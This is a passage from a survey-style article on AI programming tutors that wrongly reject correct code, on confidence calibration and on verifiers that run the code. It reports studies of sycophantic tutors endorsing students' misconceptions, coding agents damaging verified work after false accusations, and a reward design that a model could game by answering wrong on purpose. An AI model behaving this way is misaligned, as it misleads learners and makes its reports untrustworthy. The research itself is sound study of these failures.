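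This helps explain why asking Jin and Chen's models for an explanation did not make them more accurate, since the explanation came too late. It may also be one reason why newer models do better, as many of them reason before answering. In Mahmud's study, models that already reasoned at length gained little from the new order. The new order also raised GPT-4.1's false-acceptance rate from 1.8% to 8.8%.

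### Style and unfamiliar code

Models might also reject correct programs because of how the programs are written, but there is little evidence that this is common. In Jin and Chen's classification, complaints about readability and speed made up only a small share of the reasons for rejection. Mahmud found that models rejected some unfashionable or newer constructs that the language allows, but these rejections are partly mistakes about the language's rules.

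Style has a clearer effect on fixes. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) tested models on faulty programs whose smallest possible repair was known. Many strong models fixed the fault but also added input checks or reorganized code that already worked. GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the programs at its high reasoning setting but made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7. A student who receives such a fix can't easily tell which change was needed.

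Crupi and colleagues suggest that models may underrate human-written code because it looks less natural to them than model-written code. In their study, eight models judged Java and Python functions written by people and by the models themselves. All eight underrated the human-written Java functions and overrated those written by models. GPT-4 Turbo's average score for the human-written functions was 0.47 too low on a scale from 0 to 1.

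The design of the study exaggerates this contrast. The researchers kept only exercises whose human-written solution passed the tests, so every human-written function deserved a 1 and no judge could overrate it. Many of the models' functions were faulty, so a judge could easily overrate them.

A fairer comparison uses only correct functions. GPT-4 Turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java functions but 28% of all correct Java functions, including the human-written ones. Bias against human code may not explain the whole gap, because the correct model-written functions are mainly for exercises that are easier for models, while the human-written ones also cover the hard exercises.

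The researchers also rewrote functions that GPT-4 Turbo had correctly accepted, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one kind of loop with another. The functions still did the same thing, but GPT-4 Turbo rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these verdicts might have changed even without a rewrite, since models don't always give the same answer twice. But if appearance does affect the verdict, beginners are at a particular disadvantage, because their correct programs often don't look like the polished code that models usually process and produce.

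## Why the tutor's confidence does not reveal its mistakes

A tutor can describe an invented error as firmly as a real one, so students can't rely on its tone to decide which replies to check. Confidence can also mean the probabilities a model assigns to its words or the percentage it states when asked how sure it is, but neither reliably shows whether a particular claim is right.

### Probabilities, percentages and tone

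A language model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. After "Your loop skips the", it might give "first" a probability of 90% and "last" 8%. These probabilities measure how likely each word is to come next, not how likely the claim is to be true. Even if the student's program is correct, "first" may be very likely because people often make this complaint about loops that start at 1.

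A student can also ask the model how sure it is. The model might answer "95%", but it generates this number as text, like the rest of the reply. The number may not match the token probabilities or the model's accuracy.

Students usually see neither figure, so they have only the tutor's tone to go by. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a trivia game about little-known capital cities to test how people react to tone. The 25 participants saw only the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on openings such as "I'm certain it's" nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements such as "The answer is" about as often. When the AI hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. "Your loop skips the first element" is a plain statement, so a student will probably take it as certain.

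Early overconfidence also had a lasting effect. In a 50-round version of the game, one group's AI confidently gave five wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, while another group's AI was too hesitant about five right ones. In the later rounds, when both AIs' wording matched their accuracy, the first group made the right choice 86% of the time and the second 98%.

### Measuring calibration

Calibration is the match between how sure a model says it is and how often it is right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence, c, with the share of its answers that are right, a. They then average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers, n, out of the total, N:

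ECE = Σ (n/N) × |a − c|

Suppose a tutor gives 100 verdicts on students' programs and states its confidence in each:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 points |
| 60% | 20 | 11 (55%) | 5 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.17. This tutor is overconfident, since its confidence exceeds its accuracy in both groups.

A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful, though. This tutor is right 71 times out of 100, so if it stated 71% for every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but the student couldn't use the confidence to tell the 29 wrong verdicts from the others. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The tutor in the table scores about 0.58,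 because most of its wrong verdicts also come with a confidence of 95%.

### How tests reward guessing

Overconfidence seems to come largely from the later stages of training. In the first stage, when a model learns to continue text, it does best if its probabilities match how often each token comes next. In OpenAI's results on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 was well calibrated after this stage but less so after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers.

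Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests encourage guessing. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the right cause of a bug. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess scores 0.3 on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is the better strategy whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined grade answers this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's repair to real software passes the unit tests.

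The researchers propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, a guess then scores p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) The 30% guess now scores 0.3 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8, on average, so the model does better to abstain. A diagnosis with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2 on average and is still worth giving.

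This argument explains why a model would guess, but not why it would state 95% confidence in the guess. If training rewards only correct answers, the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so it does nothing to correct an inflated number. It is less clear whether such training also inflates the number. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on mathematics, and overconfidence increased.

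In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the same model to write code and got the opposite result. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.418 to 0.182. The share of correct programs rose from 46% to 58%, which by itself narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy, but probably explains only part of the drop. After training, the stated confidence was still off by about 18 percentage points on average.

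### How preference training discourages doubt

Developers also train models on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict which one they will choose, and the language model learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

*Relying on the Unreliable* found that training on human preferences penalizes hedging. An open reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedged statements −1.86. In the human comparisons used to train such reward models, hedges were slightly more common in the rejected texts (5.02%) than in the chosen ones (4.47%), and so were expressions of certainty (2.95% and 2.72%). The raters therefore disliked hedging but didn't favor expressions of certainty, which pushes a model toward plain statements. Readers trust plain statements almost as much as expressions of certainty.

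Reward models can also favor replies that give a high confidence score. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached a high or low confidence score at random to copies of the same reply. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the reply was bad. Language models also stated higher confidence after preference training than before it.

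When the researchers trained a reward model to prefer low confidence on bad replies, the language model became better calibrated without losing accuracy. These experiments used models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in a current commercial tutor is unknown.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning helps with calibration as well as with verdicts. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons, although the published tables show identical results for two of the six, so the evidence may be slightly weaker. On one set of trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B and 0.042 for a reasoning model built on it.

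The model's stated confidence became more accurate as its reasoning went on, and calibration got worse when the researchers removed the steps in which it tried alternatives or went back on an earlier idea. A tutor's confidence might also be more accurate if it checks whether `best` already holds the first number before reporting an error in the loop. But the study used general knowledge and reasoning questions, not code.

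*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still describes overconfidence in large reasoning models, whose stated confidence clusters in a narrow range. Fan and colleagues found similar clustering on code. One of the training methods they tested left only ten usable confidence cut-offs, and about half of the model's answers had the highest confidence value. Roughly 14% of those answers were wrong, and a user who wanted fewer mistakes could not choose a stricter cut-off.

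### Confidence signals for code fixes

Token probabilities may be more useful than stated percentages for judging a proposed fix. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, April 2026) tested this on 14 open models that repaired bugs and security vulnerabilities and revised code in response to a reviewer's comment.

The average probability of all the tokens in a fix is the obvious signal, but it can hide an uncertain token because most of a fix copies the old code, and a model gives those tokens very high probabilities. Suppose a fix has 20 tokens, 19 with a probability of 99% and one, the choice between `>` and `>=`, with 40%. The average is still 96%, although the fix depends on the uncertain token. The lowest token probability, 40%, is a much better warning. This minimum was the best of the five signals that Lin and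 colleagues compared.

The minimum token probability does not directly give the chance that a fix is right, so the researchers converted it using Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples whose correctness is already known. For bug repair, they used 1,917 such examples. After scaling, the minimum had an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.08 on new bugs. When they scaled the average token probability instead, the curve gave almost the same confidence to every fix for five of the 14 models, so for those models it could not separate good fixes from bad ones.

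The researchers also simulated a tool that withholds every fix below a chosen confidence. With well-calibrated confidence, a threshold of 0.7 should mean that at least about 70% of the fixes shown are right. The table gives the highest thresholds that still left any fixes to show, using the best model for each task. The last column covers the minimum and two related signals, with separate curves for different groups of similar examples:

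| Task | A fix counts as right if it | Signals that average the whole fix | Signals that focus on uncertain tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug repair | Matches the developer's fix | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Bug repair | Is closer to the developer's fix than the old code | 0.68 | 0.87–0.91 |
| Vulnerability repair | Is closer to the developer's fix than the old code | 0.36–0.37 | 0.54–0.65 |
| Vulnerability repair | Passes the checking tool | 0.74 | 0.77–0.85 |
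| Reviewer's comment | Matches the developer's revision | 0.23–0.24 | 0.41–0.90 |
| Reviewer's comment | Is closer to the developer's revision than the old code | 0.42 | 0.55–0.90 |

For bug repair, even the better signals could not guarantee that 90% of the fixes shown would match the developer's. That standard is strict because a different fix may also work, but a fix can be closer to the developer's and still fail. The figures in the last column may be too favorable, because the researchers appear to have used the test data to choose the settings for the separate curves.

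The bugs and vulnerabilities in the study were real violations of a coding rule, so the results apply only to wrong fixes, not to invented errors. A model asked to repair a correct program could write an unnecessary empty-list check with high probability on every token.

### Rewarding a model for abstaining

A tutor could also abstain from making a diagnosis when it lacks support for one. Simply allowing this removes many confident errors but also many right answers. In *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, Okutomi (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no factual questions. When the model had to answer, it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80% on 21.1% of the questions. When it was allowed to abstain, this share fell to 2.8%, but the model answered only 42.7% of the questions, and about a quarter of those answers were wrong.

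Okutomi also tested whether confident errors are fragile enough for a small disturbance to expose them. Slightly disturbing the input to three open models changed their internal activity about as much on questions that GPT-4.1 mini had confidently answered wrong as on those it had confidently answered right. This is only indirect evidence, because the open models may have made different errors. But it suggests that a wrong answer can be quite stable, so a tutor that repeats a diagnosis may just be repeating a mistake.

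Telling the model what an error costs can make abstention more selective. In *I-CALM* (2026), Zong, Li and colleagues announced a payoff of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. They also asked the model for its confidence and gave it a few principles about honesty. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts:

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers kept |
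|---|---|---|---|
| No special instruction | 97% | 53.3% | 99.4% |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 46.8% |
| Payoffs, confidence and principles | 56.4% | 35.5% | 80.8% |
| Keeping the answers with the highest stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 82.2% |

When GPT-5 mini was simply permitted to abstain, it withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. The payoffs avoided this, but for this model, keeping only the most confident answers worked slightly better. The model also didn't follow the payoffs very closely. If p is the chance of being right, answering beats abstaining only when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which means p must be above 70%. A model that applied this rule accurately would be right on more than 70% of the questions it answered, but GPT-5 mini was right on 64.5%.

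Developers can instead penalize overconfidence during training, although a badly designed reward can make a model worse. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes rewards that depend on both whether the answer is right and the stated confidence, c. One reward is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model that tries to answer correctly and has a 60% chance of being right does best by stating 60%, for an average reward of −0.24. But it could get 0, the highest possible reward, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%.

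Adding 1 point for a right answer solves this problem, because the honest answer now earns 0.36 on average while the deliberate mistake still earns 0. Fan and colleagues tested this corrected reward on code and got an ECE of 0.075, compared with 0.182 when they rewarded only correctness. The share of correct programs was slightly lower, at 55% instead of 58%. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training a model's stated confidence likewise made most of its remaining errors low-confidence instead of confident.

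### Asking the tutor how sure it is

The simplest remedy is to have the tutor state a percentage with each diagnosis. This can help to rank diagnoses, so that an instructor knows which to check first. In Fan and colleagues' code experiments, even the model with no extra training had an AUROC of 0.69, so its stated confidence did contain some information about which programs were right. (A student who asks "are you sure?" after the reply has a different problem, because the model may simply give way.)

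But the percentage is not a reliable measure of how often the diagnoses are right. In the example with 100 verdicts, an instructor who wanted 90% of the diagnoses shown to be right might show only those with a stated confidence of at least 90%. Only 75% of those would be right, and no other cut-off would do better. The instructor can learn this only from labeled data, which are past diagnoses that somebody has checked.

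A small sample isn't enough to estimate the tutor's accuracy precisely. If the instructor checks 20 of the verdicts that the tutor marked "95%" and finds 15 right, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 51% to 91%. With 150 right out of 200, it runs from about 68% to 81%.

The labeled data should also come from the kind of work the tutor will see. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with the corrected reward and then tested it on code, its ECE was 0.228, about three times as high as after training on code. Lin and colleagues had a similar problem with reviewers' comments, which vary more than bug reports. A single curve fitted to older comments left an ECE above 0.14 for most models. A threshold set on last year's exercises, or before a change of model, may therefore be wrong for this year's students. The labeled data also needs to include correct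 programs, or it can't be used to measure invented errors.

None of these studies measured how well a tutor's confidence matches its accuracy on students' programs. Lin and colleagues came closest, but they used professional code and older open models, and they didn't ask the models to state their confidence. Many tutors also couldn't use the signals from that study, because they rely on commercial models whose token probabilities may not be available. Zong and colleagues could not get them for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

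## How a wrong claim carries through a conversation

A student who believes an invented error will probably change the program to fix it and introduce a real error. When the student asks for help again, the model receives the changed program and its own earlier reply, and it may build on the false claim. It may also drop a correct diagnosis because the student objects.

### How a correct program gets worse

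The correct `largest` function from earlier loops over `range(1, len(xs))`. The student asks whether it is right, and the tutor replies, "The last position in a list is `len(xs) - 1`, so your loop goes one step too far. Use `range(1, len(xs) - 1)`." The statement about the last position is true, but the error is invented, because `range` already stops before `len(xs)`.

At this point, running the program once would disprove the claim, because a loop that went too far would crash on every list. But some tutors can't run code, and a student who doubts the program may see no reason to question the tutor.

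The student makes the change and tries [3, 9, 4]. The program still returns 9, so the edit seems fine. Comparing the old and new versions on several lists would reveal the bug it introduced, but a beginner may not have kept the old version. Then an automatic test shows that the program returns 4 for [3, 4, 9].

When the student passes this on, the tutor has a real fault to diagnose, and the last edit is the obvious suspect. But the conversation already contains the tutor's statement that the new loop is the right one. A model that treats this as settled has to blame another line. It might suggest `>=` instead of `>`, and when that doesn't help, starting with `best = 0` and looping from position 0:

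| Version | [3, 9, 4] | [3, 4, 9] | [-5, -2, -9] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | 9 | 9 | -2 |
| Loop shortened | 9 | 4 | -2 |
| `>` changed to `>=` | 9 | 4 | -2 |
| `best = 0`, loop from position 0 | 9 | 4 | 0 |

The program now has two real faults. Undoing all three edits would fix both, but a student who thinks the original was broken is unlikely to try that.

### Why a model builds on its own mistake

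Models often fail to correct an error in their own output even when they can correct the same error in someone else's. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites Tsui, who calls this the "self-correction blind spot" and found an average rate of 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason at length.

*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) found that models rejected a wrong claim more often when the same text came from an outside source instead of their own reasoning. Telling a model to distrust itself did not have this effect. The models often worked out the right answer but did not go back and reject the claim. A student might get a better answer by pasting the tutor's advice into a new conversation and presenting it as someone else's, but this is only a guess because the experiments concerned a model's private reasoning.

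A model's performance also drops when a user reveals a task bit by bit. According to *Geometry of Divergence* (2026), Laban and colleagues measured an average drop of 39% across six kinds of task and attributed it to models answering too early and relying too much on earlier turns. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), removing the model's past replies partly restored its performance on math problems. When those replies were left in, a detail the model had invented in one turn could carry through several more and spoil the final answer.

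*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes the drop to miscommunication between user and model. That explanation seems less relevant when a tutor has the full requirement from the start, but the tutor's earlier replies remain in the conversation either way. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that extra training reversed 75% to 100% of the drop on math problems.

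Repeated editing can damage a program even if nobody makes a false claim. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models 542 Python tasks, each followed by seven requests for changes that had to preserve what already worked. Depending on the model, the changes broke behavior that had been correct in 40% to 73% of the tasks. The steepest losses came after requests to validate input or accept more types of input, which tutors often suggest to beginners. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so newer ones may do better.

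Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models 538 faulty Python programs with an instruction that confidently named the wrong part of the code as the cause. The three open models repaired fewer programs with this instruction than with no diagnosis at all. Yet when asked separately whether the instruction identified the real cause, the models mostly answered that it did not.

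The researchers then took the programs that had got worse and, for up to five rounds, gave the models a failing test and a new wrong instruction. The models became no better at resisting these instructions as the failures mounted. They then had five rounds without bad advice to repair the damage, but most programs never did better on the tests than the original faulty version. Because only damaged programs entered these rounds, the results don't show how often one wrong diagnosis leads to this outcome. The models also had only the damaged version to work from, whereas a student who has kept the original can go back to it.

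### How often a conversation contains an invented error

A low rate per reply can add up over a conversation. In the Scratch pilot by Jacobs and colleagues, the tutor invented an error in 4.8% of its replies, and a conversation had 5.2 replies on average. If every reply carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one invented error in a conversation would be:

1 − (1 − 0.048)^5.2 ≈ 0.23, or 23%

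But the replies in a conversation are not independent. The model may repeat an invented error or build on it, and some programs are easier to misread than others. Both effects concentrate the errors in fewer conversations.

Suppose that after a reply with an invented error, the next reply had a 50% chance of containing another. For the overall rate to stay at 4.8%, that chance would have to be about 2.5% after a reply without an invented error. About 14% of conversations would then contain invented errors, with an average of 1.7 in each, compared with 1.1 if the replies were independent. The six invented errors in the pilot can have affected at most six of its 24 conversations, or 25%.

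Mistakes can also make a conversation longer. The researcher in the pilot kept asking until the program worked, so a bad reply could lead to more replies, each with its own chance of error. A student who acts on an invented error may also put a real fault into the program. If the tutor then blames the wrong line, that counts as a misdiagnosis, so a count of invented errors misses part of the harm that the first one caused.

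### The hallucination loop

In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), Huang, Mustafin and colleagues watched programmers get stuck in this way. They randomly assigned volunteers to debug with or without GPT-4o mini. Four people assigned to the model did not turn up, which left 10 programmers working with it and 15 without. Each had up to two hours to debug nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language in which the code includes a precise statement of what each part must do. A program called AutoProof then tried to prove mathematically that a proposed fix met this statement.

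The programmers without the model solved more tasks and submitted fewer wrong solutions. Nobody with the model solved the hardest task, finding the first occurrence of a number in a sorted list. Novices did better with the model, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. The groups were too small for a detailed statistical analysis, so these differences are only suggestive.

In the recordings, the researchers saw what they call a "hallucination loop". The model proposed a plausible but wrong fix, the programmer tried it, and the proof failed. The programmer then kept trying to repair the fix, and the proof kept failing. This happened mostly on the two hardest tasks. In a related case, the model's answer contained the right fix among several irrelevant ones, and the programmer tried them one by one but gave up before reaching the right one.

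AutoProof rejected the wrong fixes, so these programmers knew the program was still faulty, but not whether to adjust the fix or abandon the diagnosis behind it. A student whose program keeps failing an automatic test has the same problem.

GPT-4o mini is a small, older model, and it probably saw little Eiffel code in training, so a current tutor for Python may cause fewer loops. But students still describe such loops. Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, surveyed 63 final-year computer engineering students in fall 2025. One wrote that the model "gave me an incorrect answer and kept digging deeper". Another said that after they tried a suggestion that didn't work, the model went back to the beginning.

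Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, looked for such problems in 900 real conversations with chatbots that teachers had set up, mostly for subjects other than programming. A model acting as judge found incorrect content in 10.1% of the conversations. Repetition loops were less common in these conversations, but they appeared in 17.8% of conversations when 100 college students tried ten of the chatbots for the researchers. Extra instructions to the chatbots reduced the rate of loops to 2.8% with another 100 students.

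### When the tutor gives way

A tutor that never revised its answers would be no safer, but a model may revise them for a bad reason. One such reason is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with what the user says or assumes, even when the user is wrong.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested what coding agents do when someone falsely blames their correct work for a later problem. In each of 365 tasks, the work was verified as correct before the accusation. The agent had records supporting the work but could not access the facts that would disprove the accusation, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence. The researchers measured damage by replaying later events, such as visits to a website, to see whether they still succeeded.

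The 14 models damaged the correct work in between 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.1% (MiniMax M2.7) of runs. The rate was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that a website had no replacement for its security certificate setting but still deleted the setting, which cut off secure access to the site.

Agents that had just built and checked the work themselves used the evidence less than agents that had taken over finished work with saved records, although the average damage was about the same. Telling two of the models not to undo verified work without new evidence they could check reduced the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2%.

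A programming tutor usually has an easier task, because it can settle many accusations by running the student's program. But a tutor that can't run code is in much the same position as these agents when a student insists that its fix is wrong.

In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) measured how tutors respond when students insist on a misconception. Their benchmark, EduFrameTrap, covers 360 misconceptions in six subjects, including computer science. The student states a misconception, the tutor responds, the student presses the tutor to agree, and the tutor responds again. The benchmark scores only the second response, which fails if the tutor endorses the misconception or seriously blurs the correction.

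The student applies one of three kinds of pressure and states the misconception tentatively, plainly or assertively. The table shows how often two models failed on the 252 misconceptions reserved for testing. The examples apply each kind of pressure to a student who wrote `range(1, len(xs) - 1)` and whom the tutor has correctly told that the loop misses the last number:

| Pressure | What the student might reply | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
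|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas from another context | "In MATLAB, a range includes its end point." | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | "My notes say that this loop is right." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't tell me it's wrong again." | 18.1% | 8.9% |

The tutors failed in 14.1% of all 4,529 responses and in about 13% of those on computer science. GPT-5.2 performed about the same however assertively the student stated the misconception.

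The true rate may be higher, because sycophancy is hard to tell from tact. The two models also judged the responses. Claude flagged 634 as sycophantic, while GPT-5.2 flagged only 120, none of them its own. Kasneci and Kasneci reviewed all 530 disagreements themselves and classed 520 as sycophantic. They also found sycophancy in 10 of 98 responses that both judges had passed. If that share held for all such responses, the overall rate would be above 20%. The student's lines came from fixed templates, so neither figure measures how often a tutor gives way to real students.

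Training a tutor to keep its position when students disagree would reduce these failures but could make its own mistakes worse. A student who objects to an invented error is right, and the tutor should withdraw it. Ideally, the tutor would change its answer when a student reports a test result, such as "[3, 4, 9] returns 4", but not when the student only says "my notes say so".

*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on medical questions. Models that had first declined to choose an answer later accepted wrong suggestions almost as often as right ones, at rates of up to 50%.

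### Whether students notice

Students often miss wrong claims that they could otherwise stop. Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study in which Tiffany Li and colleagues planted factual errors in a chatbot for introductory statistics. The 177 participants could check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine, and they earned a small bonus for reporting problems, but they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

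Participants who encountered the errors also did worse on the practice problems, getting 25% to 30% right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made no errors. This gap is for problems on the same topic as the error, so a chatbot that makes only occasional mistakes would lower scores less on average. Some of the gap may also come from differences between the groups, because *Can learners navigate imperfect generative pedagogical chatbots* describes the study as a quasi-experiment.

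Participants who trusted the chatbot less reported more errors. Some checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work well for beginners. Participants who knew less about the subject also lost more accuracy when they encountered errors. A programming student can check an answer faster than these participants could, since running the code is quicker than searching a textbook.

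Making people think before they get help may not solve the problem. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) compared three designs, including a chatbot that users had to unlock by engaging with the task. The 398 participants judged passages with 62% to 66% accuracy, with no significant differences between the designs. But when participants detected a flaw, those with the unlockable chatbot identified its type 90% of the time, compared with 78% for those with a standard chatbot.

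High ratings from students are weak evidence that feedback is correct. In *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025) checked 2,389 pieces of GPT-4 feedback on a statistics mock exam and found errors in 7%, although the model had the correct answers. Of the students surveyed, 93% rated the feedback useful. Most of it was correct, so the rating may be fair, but it doesn't show that the students noticed the errors. Some errors were easy to spot, such as rejecting 0.3021 euros because the sample solution gave 30 cents, while others were convincing but wrong explanations of a concept.

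Many students judge an answer by their impression of it. When Shoufan and Esmaeil asked students how they recognize hallucinations, 54% of the 96 usable comments described signs such as an illogical or overlong answer. The other 46% described a check, but about three in ten of those checks involved going back to the same model, for example to repeat the question or ask how confident it was.

The children in the Scratch study rarely objected to what the tutor told them. Only 54 of their 1,216 spoken prompts (4.4%) corrected it, and some of those corrections were about its tone or pace. When one child told the tutor that the program wasn't running properly, the tutor replied that this was great. The child noticed the problem with this reply but mentioned it to someone else in the room.

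## Verifiers that run the code

Students often miss a tutor's mistakes, so it helps if the tutor software catches them first. The most direct way is to run the student's program, then run it again with the proposed fix.

### The basic procedure

A beginner's program may loop forever or damage files, so a tutor should run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the program can do. The tutor in *Enhancing Python Programming Education with an AI-Powered Code Helper* (2025) first checks the syntax without running the program. It then runs the program in a sandbox with at most 10% of the processor's capacity and 512 MB of memory, and stops the program if it exceeds either limit.

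A verifier can use the sandbox as follows:

1. Run the student's program on a set of tests, each with a valid input and the expected output.
2. Let the tutor claim a fault only if the program fails a test.
3. Apply the proposed fix to a copy of the program and run the copy on the same tests.
4. Let the tutor use the fix, or a hint based on it, only if the copy passes.

Suppose a student submits the correct `largest` function, and the model drafts the reply "Start with `best = 0`." On the test [-3, -1], the student's program correctly returns -1, but the version with the fix returns 0. The software discards the draft, and the tutor can tell the student that the program passed every test.

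The original program's result was enough to block this claim. Running the fix matters more when the program is faulty. The loop that stops too early fails on [3, 4, 9], so the tutor may report a fault, but changing `>` to `>=` still gives 4, so the software withholds that fix. There are four possible results:

| Student's program | Program with the fix | What the tutor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | Withdraw the claim, because the fix does harm |
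| Passes | Passes | Withdraw the claim, because the tests show no fault |
| Fails | Passes | Report the fault and give a hint |
| Fails | Fails | Report the failed test and look for another fix |

This procedure needs tests with correct expected outputs. Many courses have them already, because they mark homework automatically.

### Comparing the program with its fix

A proposed fix can also serve as evidence when there are few tests. Jin and Chen built a filter on this idea to reduce the false rejections that came with their longest prompt. It runs only when a model has rejected a program and supplied a fix. Besides the benchmark's tests, it uses extra inputs that GPT-4o generates from the requirement. The filter can use these inputs without knowing the right outputs, because it compares the two programs with each other. It applies these rules:

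- If both programs pass the tests and give the same output on every generated input, the fix changes nothing, so the filter reverses the rejection.
- If the original passes and the fixed version fails, the fix does harm, so the filter reverses the rejection.
- If the original fails and the fixed version passes, the filter keeps the rejection.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and has the model judge again, up to twice, with the failed tests in the prompt. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

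The filter also keeps the rejection if both programs pass the tests but give different outputs on a generated input. If [-3, -1] is one of the tests, with -1 as the expected output, the `best = 0` fix fails and the filter reverses the rejection. If [-3, -1] is only a generated input, the programs output -1 and 0, and the filter cannot determine which is right, so it keeps the rejection and the invented error remains.

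The filter can also approve a faulty program. Suppose the only test is [3, 9, 4]. The loop that stops too early and the version with `>=` both pass it, and both return 4 on [3, 4, 9]. The filter reverses a correct rejection only because the proposed fix was useless.

In Jin and Chen's experiment, the filter cut the average false-rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose slightly for most models. GPT-4o's rate on HumanEval, for example, rose from zero to 1.8%. But the MBPP tests never ran, so on that benchmark the filter had little evidence beyond the comparison between the two programs.

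### A re-test with working tests

Farrag ran the same filter on the newer models' reviews of Python programs, this time with working MBPP tests and with GPT-6 Luna generating the inputs. The six models had made 195 false rejections with a usable fix, and the filter reversed 62 of them:

| Result of running both programs | False rejections | Filter's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Same output on every generated input | 39 | Reversed |
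| Only the fixed version failed a test or crashed | 23 | Reversed |
| Different outputs on a generated input | 82 | Kept |
| Only the original crashed or did not finish on a generated input | 35 | Kept |
| Inconclusive | 16 | Kept |

This lowered the false-rejection rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, a much smaller improvement than in the original study. But many of the rejections that the filter kept were justified, because the supposedly correct programs had real defects. Farrag examined the 82 cases in which the original and fixed versions gave different outputs. The requirement allowed the input in 64 of these, and it supported the fixed version's output in 57 of the 64 and the original's in two. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs not shown to be defective.

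The filter also turned 11 correct rejections of faulty programs into acceptances, which raised the false-acceptance rate from 0.8% to 1.2%. When Farrag left the MBPP tests switched off, as in the original study, the filter did this 19 times.

The filter worked about as well when its only tests were the examples printed in the requirement, with a false-rejection rate of 8.5%. Most of its reversals came from comparing the two programs, and for MBPP the printed examples were the same as the hidden tests. A tutor could therefore use a filter like this for an exercise that comes with only a few examples.

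The generated inputs must have the right form, though. For some graph exercises, GPT-6 Luna produced inputs that the programs were not written to handle. At least five of the reversals depended on such inputs, which can't be used to judge whether the programs are correct.

### Showing the results to the model

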